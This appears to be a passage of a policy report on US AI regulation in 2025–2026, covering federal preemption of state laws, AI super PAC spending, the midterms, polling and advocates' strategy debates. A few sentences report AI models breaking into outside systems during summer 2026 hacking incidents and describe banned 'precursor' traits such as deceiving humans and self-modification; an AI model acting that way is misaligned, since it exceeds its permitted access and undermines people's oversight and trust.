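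Duties that companies dislike need the protection of a statute more than services they want do. Voluntary testing survived in both countries without a law because developers and ministers each gained from it. Compulsory reporting had no such support, but if a statute had required it, Trump would at least have needed a majority in Congress to end it.

Voluntary promises can also become law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California required large developers to do so the following year. The accord's signatories acknowledged that its measures might eventually belong in legislation. Congress could model a law on their first audits, or opponents could cite those audits to argue that no law is needed.

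## The fight in Congress and the 2026 elections over state AI laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A federal law can be a "floor", which sets minimum duties and leaves stricter state laws in force, or a "ceiling", which replaces them. Since 2025 the Trump administration, Republican leaders in Congress and several large technology companies have tried to preempt state AI laws. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a federal law on frontier AI. California's law was in force, New York's was due to take effect in January, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers of Congress.

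### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. It was part of the tax bill that also cut the clean energy subsidies. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and other technology companies and investors wanted to block state AI laws because, they said, nobody could comply with 50 different sets of rules and stay ahead of China.

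The clause's opponents had little else in common. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected that Congress was taking power from the states. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also wrote to oppose it. Unions, child safety organisations, consumer groups and AI safety groups campaigned against it, and so did right-wing populists such as Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, who distrust large technology companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, said she would have voted against the bill, which passed by one vote, if she had known about the clause.

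In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with him on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices. But a state law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child safety campaigners and Bannon thought this made the exemptions worthless, and Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

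That vote overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once he had lost, and kept working on preemption afterwards. Senate procedure also helped his opponents because, unlike the European governments that disliked the AI Act's rules for models, senators could delete one clause and keep the rest of the bill.

### The executive order and the lawsuits

The White House next tried to put the ban into a defence bill, as the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). When that failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the attorney general was to form a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and states with such laws could lose broadband money and other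 grants. The White House said it would leave alone laws that prevented fraud or protected consumers and children.

The administration lost some allies over the order, and states kept pursuing AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that an executive order cannot override a state law. State legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a frontier AI law that followed the approach of California and New York and added independent audits.

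In June 2026 ABC News reported no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money from one over an AI law. But on 24 April the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI challenging Colorado's law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), this was the first time the federal government had joined a case against a state AI law. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made developers discriminate to avoid unequal results, while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

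*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado replaced that law in May, but that the administration still used the old version as its main example in a July proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological.

The department then supported xAI in a second case, a challenge to a Minnesota law that bans tools for making sexual images of people from ordinary photographs. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law. It argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the industry. This was hard to reconcile with the promise to leave consumer and child protection alone.

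Neither case concerned a frontier AI law, and the equal protection argument would be hard to reuse against one, because a duty to publish a safety framework does not treat people differently by race or sex. To challenge California's or New York's frontier AI law, the department would need another argument, such as that the state is regulating commerce beyond its borders.

### Proposals for a federal standard

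In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, published a draft bill that offered federal safety rules in return for limited preemption. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks. Trahan's office said the draft would also move the states' audit and whistleblower rules to the federal level, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

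In exchange, the states would have received potentially larger penalties than California's law allows. The draft's maximum penalty was $1 million a day, so a developer that broke the rules for 90 days could have owed $90 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Two more Democrats and two more Republicans backed the draft, but AI safety groups that wanted federal rules opposed it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" because it would make federal rules the most that states could require instead of the least. His group ran ads against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but noted that states already did far more to protect children and consumers.

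The three-year limit was better for the states than these objections suggest. Like Trump's temporary tariff, the preemption would have expired unless Congress extended it. But three years is a long time in AI, and during that time states could not have filled any gaps that opened as federal rules fell out of date.

By September senators were discussing a stricter bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who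 should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

In 14 months, Cruz had moved from banning state rules without replacing them to negotiating a federal power to stop a product. Some AI company leaders had also changed their tone, calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up after models broke into outside systems that summer, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought China would gain from it.

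After the November elections, House Democrats planned rules that would leave stricter state laws in place. Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, describes a series of bills in preparation. Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte introduced over the summer.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules | Position in early December 2026 |
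|---|---|---|---|
| House clause, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws | None | Defeated in the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to grants | None | In force, with little effect on states |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Safety frameworks, audits, penalties of up to $1m a day | Followed by the FRONTIER Act |
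| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | Duty of care, power to block models | Not passed |
| House Democratic plans, November 2026 | Stricter state laws stay | In Trahan's version, evaluators inside the largest developers, reports of near misses, power to pause models | Planned for 2027 |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

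### Why the opponents of preemption disagree about what to pass

The groups could defeat the moratorium as long as each preferred its own state laws to none, but to agree on a federal law, they have to choose whose problem it will solve and what they will give up for it.

Preemption itself can divide governors from AI safety groups. A governor who wants to keep state authority may prefer no federal law to a strict one that overrides the states. An AI safety group might accept the strict law if it bound every frontier developer in the country, especially since most states have no frontier rules to lose. This difference could have helped the June draft. Most laws on chatbots and children concern how companies offer a product, so an override limited to model development might have left those laws in place. Safety groups opposed the draft anyway, partly because they feared that courts would read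 "development" broadly.

Data centres also divide supporters of AI safety rules. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and Indivisible, a progressive network, joined Bleeding the Future, a campaign of more than 50 groups that asks candidates to refuse money from the AI industry's largest super PAC. The campaign objects to surveillance, the replacement of workers and unlimited data centre construction. Unions share the worry about jobs, but their members also build data centres. Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO union federation, said "Data centers will be built" (Stanciuc, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, 2026).

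The groups also compete for time in Congress. Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI to concentrate on child safety bills. Child safety groups can win a law on chatbots without helping people worried about biological weapons, and the reverse is also true, so either side may find a separate deal tempting.

AI companies are also divided. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium and has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation, while OpenAI's president helped fund their opponents. Some Democrats would go further than any company wants and ban superintelligent AI.

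### Leading the Future and Public First

A super PAC is a political committee that is allowed to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but not to coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with a reported $100 million, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Carson, who opposed the June draft, helped found it, and Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026.

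Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the midterms. The total includes Anthropic's money, so it does not measure spending against regulation. The centre favours tighter limits on campaign money and treats both camps as one small industry trying to buy influence.

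That criticism partly applies to Public First. Anthropic's money solved the organising problem that Olson described, but it also gave opponents a fair reason to raise the "bootleggers and Baptists" argument, since new rules might cost Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

Leading the Future ran into trouble with donors before the election. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after complaints from OpenAI staff, and a spokesman for another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin write for the newsletter Transformer, whose reporting may have helped provoke the complaints. The network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and still had more than $20 million. Some of the money it spent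 went to Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

Smaller safety groups were also spending. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First gave another $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills and was running for Congress.

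### Alex Bores's defeat

The most expensive contest between the networks was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, finished second. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, roughly $23 million in all. A lower tally puts the total at $21.3 million.

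Leading the Future had opposed the sponsor of a frontier AI law, who ran for higher office and lost, and it could present the result as a warning to other legislators. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The result is not very encouraging for Public First either, because it lost despite outspending its opponent by nearly two to one. The Democrats running in the district broadly agreed on AI, so other differences probably mattered more to voters. Some of the advertising against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use, and did not address AI regulation.

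### The November results

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to the Associated Press count in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

Among competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million to support her. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network spent about $5 million more in the general election, mostly in safe seats.

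Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. In a Fortune tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. Republicans who supported AI rules do not seem to have escaped the swing against their party.

Reports on the election often combine AI money with the much larger sums from the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined total at $250 million, including about $170 million from cryptocurrency groups. AI groups on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

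Cryptocurrency groups also provide the clearest example of a misleading success rate. Their main network, Fairshake, said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. By White's count, they won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56 per cent. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's approach, so its record in safe races should also be separated from its record in competitive ones. White found that AI groups were also undefeated in races their candidates were certain to win. According to Hashim (2026), *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Leading the Future entered only one competitive general election race and lost it. One race is too few to calculate a meaningful success rate.

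### What the results show about money

Several million dollars was not enough to save Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, in a very bad year for his party. The results do not show what effect the money had, because nobody knows how he would have done without it. Donors also choose whom to support, so a network can look powerful or useless depending on whether it backs likely winners or struggling candidates, even if its advertisements have the same effect.

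In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman concluded from dozens of field experiments that campaign contact hardly ever changes how people vote in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters cannot simply follow their party. This gives some reason to think Bores's primary was a better place for AI groups to spend money than South Carolina. But both sides spent heavily in that primary, so their effects may have cancelled out.

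Campaign money can also work without swaying any voters, because a legislator who sees a colleague attacked may quietly drop a bill. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and White thinks the fear this created gave the cryptocurrency industry much of its leverage in Congress. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 despite heavy spending against him by the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Legislators' votes on AI bills in 2027 will be better evidence of whether they still fear this kind of spending.

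### What voters wanted

In November, voters chose restrictions in all but one of more than 40 local measures on data centres. Trahan adds that voters in exit polls named AI and data centres as a major factor in their choice for Congress, and concludes that candidates who promised rules on AI won. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats. Hashim, who supports strong regulation, thinks AI decided some local votes but not the election. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

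A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of how people view frontier AI rules. They may be worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and a law requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities would not address any of these.

Polls that ask about AI directly find wider concerns. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and the parties differed little on either. So people other than specialists also fear losing control of AI. But people can call a goal a high priority in a survey without voting on it, and job losses are easier to picture than a loss of control. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could imagine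 driverless trucks running up and down the highway all day.

*Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken in mid-September, lets readers compare views of the issue with views of the president.

| | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI (*Trump and AI* (2026)) | 76% | 80% | 73% |
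| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 19% | 4% | 40% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 29% | 10% | 42% |
| Approve of Trump as president (*Trump and AI*) | 37% | 4% | 77% |

The parties were seven points apart on safety. But "safety" is a broad term, and a parent thinking of chatbots and a researcher thinking of biological weapons would give the same answer. Other polls also found majorities for caution. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the poll that Stanciuc reports, over 70 per cent of respondents in Iowa and Ohio supported safety measures.

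### Whether opinion is dividing by party

Opinion on AI is still far less divided along party lines than opinion on climate policy. Republicans were less worried than Democrats about the pace of AI, but more than half of them still thought it was too fast. The AP-NORC poll found larger partisan gaps over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In that poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

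The 42 per cent of Republicans who were unsure about Trump's handling of AI could move either way. Hardly any of them were unsure about his presidency as a whole, so it seems that many had not yet connected AI with party loyalty. Many Canadians made that connection with the carbon charge, and these Republicans may do the same with AI if Trump fights a Democratic Congress over it.

Politicians are starting to give voters such cues. In *Where the candidates stand on AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) finds clear dividing lines among the front-runners for the 2028 presidential election. The nearly unanimous vote in Illinois suggests that state legislatures are less divided.

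### What changes in January 2027

Democratic majorities will decide which bills reach a vote, so a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules in return has almost no chance of passing before 2029. Committee chairs will also be able to issue subpoenas (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). They could use them to obtain documents that companies have not published about the summer's hacking incidents.

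Passing a new law will be harder. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stresses that Trump can still veto any bill. On the morning after the election Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, and every Democrat in favour, they would need this many Republican votes:

| | Senate | House |
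|---|---|---|
| To pass a bill that Trump signs | 4 | 0 |
| To override a veto, if every member votes | 11 | 29 |

Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat has weakened the advisers who opposed regulation and AI companies are now more careful about fighting Congress. That is possible, but Trump spent 2025 and 2026 trying to get rid of state laws and would probably want the bill to preempt them in return for his signature. House Democrats would then have to choose between the stricter state laws they have promised to protect and a federal law that binds every frontier developer.

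If they cannot agree, the state laws stay in force, which suits the moratorium's opponents better than its supporters. The Justice Department can keep challenging state laws in court, since Democrats could forbid this only through a law that Trump could veto. Until Trump leaves office, his veto also prevents Democrats from passing a federal AI law alone, as they did the Inflation Reduction Act. They will need either his signature or dozens of Republican votes to override his veto, and a law passed with that support would be harder for a later Republican Congress to repeal.

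## Which allies AI safety advocates should seek, and when to legislate

The groups that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws agreed on little else. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether safety advocates should try to keep those groups together, how early to legislate, who should supervise developers and how much to demand.

### A narrow effort or a broad alliance

Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst, has argued since 2024 that opponents will hold safety advocates responsible for their allies' motives. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, for example, critics could portray the bill as a way to protect actors from AI. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (early 2025), Leicht warned against "poisoned wins", such as joining threatened industries to fight job losses or environmentalists to oppose data centres. He argued that if AI replaced the workers anyway, people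 would remember the safety movement for resisting progress. He wanted advocates to give up some of their proposals to win over Republicans, and thought that merely renaming AI safety "AI security" would fool nobody.

A narrow effort has little to bargain with. Leicht himself thought expert briefings had stopped working, because politicians now believed they understood AI and could easily look up which side an expert was on. Voters supported safety rules in polls but did not rank them among their priorities.

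themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, makes the case for learning from the populist left. The writer, who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce developers' profits. Advocates should therefore not count on OpenAI or Anthropic once strict rules are on the table. Anthropic's record fits this only in part, since it endorsed SB 53 but was hesitant about the stricter SB 1047.

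Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, go further and treat jobs as part of AI safety. They cite research finding that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. They answer those who would focus only on catastrophes by arguing that a slow loss of work and shared prosperity could itself build up to one. An alliance might split over their proposal that developers publish model weights and training data to weaken the largest companies, because many safety advocates worry about publishing the weights of dangerous models.

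Support for labour rules may also depend on what happens to employment. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey in 11 countries from spring 2024. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created jobs. Radical-right voters reacted as strongly as other voters. An alliance with labour could therefore attract voters from every party, but they might lose interest if the jobs came back, even if the models were no safer.

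Some advocates have already tried to build a broad alliance. In March 2026 Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups issued a declaration of 34 principles, including keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, was due to join Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders at an event (Curi, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety spun out a conservative group, Humans First, now led by a former Tea Party organiser (The New York Times, *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, 2026).

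Allies can agree on principles more easily than on a bill. Sanders (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited warnings of catastrophe as a reason to halt data centre construction until Congress protected the public from AI. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), new centres would then need union labour and local consent, and could not receive federal subsidies or raise electricity bills. These terms give several allies something they want, but none of the terms would make a model safer. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) suggests that AI companies may welcome the focus on data centres, because they can lose many local fights and still build as many centres as they need.

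Opponents have attached labels to the alliance, as Leicht expected. The Jerusalem Post reported that Senator Tim Sheehy blamed opposition to data centres on "globalist and communist lobbying" and that the investor Joe Lonsdale complained of "crazy populists". Both men already opposed restrictions, so their remarks do not show that the labels put off anyone else.

Leicht has since moved towards a middle position. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), he advises tying each frontier rule to an issue voters already care about. For instance, a child safety law could require testing models for deception and flattery rather than checking users' ages. He thinks negotiators would drop a standalone frontier rule as soon as it got in the way of something more popular. The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is a counterexample, since it stood apart from the rest of the Act and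 survived.

### Safety as cover for large companies

Some potential allies distrust the safety movement. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some critics of AI companies dismiss warnings of extinction as industry hype. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made a more careful version of this argument, saying that talk of future catastrophe had distracted from present harms, such as discriminatory systems, and brought governments closer to the industry. Most safety work was voluntary, and companies helped to set the standards. When California proposed binding rules in SB 1047, much of the industry fought them. OpenAI lobbied against the bill 15 months after its CEO, Sam Altman, told the Senate that regulation was "essential".

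SB 1047 is also the best evidence in the advocates' defence. Those who wrote and supported the bill wanted something most large developers did not, so they were not simply working for those companies. The institute could answer, as Yew and Judge do, that safety work helps companies keep the rules voluntary. That may be right, but the criticism applies to companies' promises and to governments that settle for them, and much less to groups that campaigned for a law with penalties.

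### Acting early or building institutions first

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes the regulation of a new technology as a race. Governments learn about the technology's harms mainly by seeing it used, but wider use also makes the industry richer and more powerful. By the time officials know which rules they need, the industry may be able to block them. Its power depends on how many votes it can deliver through its workforce, donations, public image and the location of its jobs. Cryptocurrency companies became the largest political donors of the 2024 American elections before Congress had settled how to regulate them.

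Callander's remedies do not require officials to know the right rules in advance. Congress could create a dedicated AI agency early, or keep the richest parts of the industry separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. Competing companies would then reveal information as they lobbied against each other.

Leicht's 2024 essay makes the main argument against legislating quickly. The drawbacks of a law against future harms appear before its benefits, and people who warn of those harms can lose credibility. He thought this had happened to advocates who left some politicians too worried about AI-designed pathogens, when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. He preferred to build government institutes first, because few people opposed them and their advice would be taken seriously once the harms were visible. He conceded that this argument is less persuasive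 if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, without a smaller accident first.

Leicht's plan does not solve Callander's problem, because the industry can gain power while an institute builds expertise. The American institute still has no authority over developers. But a hostile president could take control of Callander's early agency. The AI Now Institute points out that the Trump administration fired Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which was supposed to be independent.

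In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advised advocates to draft laws that could not yet pass and have them ready when an incident revived interest. In the meantime, they could promote measures with other uses, such as planning for cyberattacks. A ready draft might have helped in California, where OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 only a week before the legislative session ended.

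### Public regulators, private certifiers and hostile administrations

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central regulator. He expects other interest groups to try to capture it, in addition to the familiar risk that officials would defer to better-informed developers. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could lobby it to limit AI products that compete with them. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also doubts that Congress would fund the regulator properly.

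Under his alternative, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer could choose whether to take part. If it met a body's standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages under ordinary liability law.

Developers would choose their own certifiers, as with auditors under the White House accord. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages. Meeting one certifier's standards costs $40 million and meeting another's costs $10 million, but both give the same legal protection. The developer saves $10 million with the strict certifier and $40 million with the lenient one. Ball's plan includes government oversight to prevent certifiers from competing by lowering their standards, but the officials who set the minimum standard would face the same lobbying and lack of information that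 he fears in a central regulator. The AI Now Institute criticised SB 813, a California bill that also offered certified developers protection from lawsuits, as a legal shield for the industry.

A third approach is to limit the damage when the government does not want to enforce a law. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* gives the example of the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could go to a federal court. A hostile department could still reject the complaint hastily, but it could not block the case by doing nothing. The article also recommends that Congress revive the technology office it closed in 1995, so that legislators depend less on lobbyists and the president for advice.

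Citizen suits under the Clean Air Act work similarly, but presidential exemptions have shown the limits of such suits. Asterisk also accepts that spreading authority would slow a good administration as well as a bad one.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most ambitious American proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. The bill would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

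The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait. These traits include the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that another listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say current models already have. By that reading, the bill would ban products that companies sell today.

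Supporters of a ban reply that disclosure laws like SB 53 do not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Sanders argues that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. Critics usually object that developers in other countries would keep building. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them.

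In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and said it might attract Republicans. The day before he first called for such a ban, the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Representative Ro Khanna had already planned a bill with a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). A narrower bill would threaten fewer companies, but it would need to define how much help from AI is too much. The original bill does not define recursive self-improvement.

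### Whether bold demands help moderate ones

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It can make moderates look reasonable, or it can discredit them by association. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donors gave more to moderate American civil rights groups as radical ones became prominent. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. Reading about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, increased people's support for a moderate group, but reading about a group's radical demands did not.

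That result gives little reason to expect much from the superintelligence ban, a radical demand pursued through ordinary legislation. A 2019 study by Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman is more encouraging. They found that milder ideas such as a carbon tax got more attention in American debate when the climate campaigner Bill McKibben urged universities to sell their fossil fuel investments. The study measured attention, though, which is easier to win than votes.

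The ban has divided supporters of regulation. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause, but his *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". This disagreement could help, because both men can present an agency or mandatory testing as the moderate choice. Senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models that same month, but the summer's hacking incidents could explain their interest just as well as the ban could. Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack too, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

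### Which predictions came true

| Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leicht, 2024: Biden's executive order was in danger | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Leicht, 2024: opponents of SB 1047 would fight the next bill more effectively | Trade groups won cuts to SB 53, but it became law |
| Leicht, early 2025: Democrats were unlikely to make AI safety a priority in 2026 | House Democrats are preparing several AI bills |
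| Callander, 2025: the industry would gain political power as it grew | Mixed |
| Ball, 2025: limits based on a model's features would date quickly, so laws should cover companies | California and New York added a revenue test but kept the computing threshold |
| Whittlestone, 2025: an incident might revive interest in safety | The 2026 hacks did |

As Callander predicted, AI companies and investors turned their wealth into political spending, but it did not all go to one side. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million from super PACs that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from those that want stricter rules. The industry split without any help from regulators, partly because Anthropic funded the side that wants stricter rules. Public sympathy, also on Callander's list, has shifted away from the industry too. The industry has kept more of its influence over the White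 House, since Trump still prefers voluntary commitments.

Leicht's warning about data centres has held up poorly so far, because local voters overwhelmingly backed restrictions. But his early 2026 forecasts that Congress would pass nothing before the midterms and that Alex Bores would lose his primary both came true. He also expected a brief chance to pass a federal law in 2027, and thought Trump would probably sign one because a veto could hurt Vice President JD Vance's presidential hopes. He expected that chance to end around late 2027, when presidential candidates would start to campaign on AI and have less reason to settle the issue.
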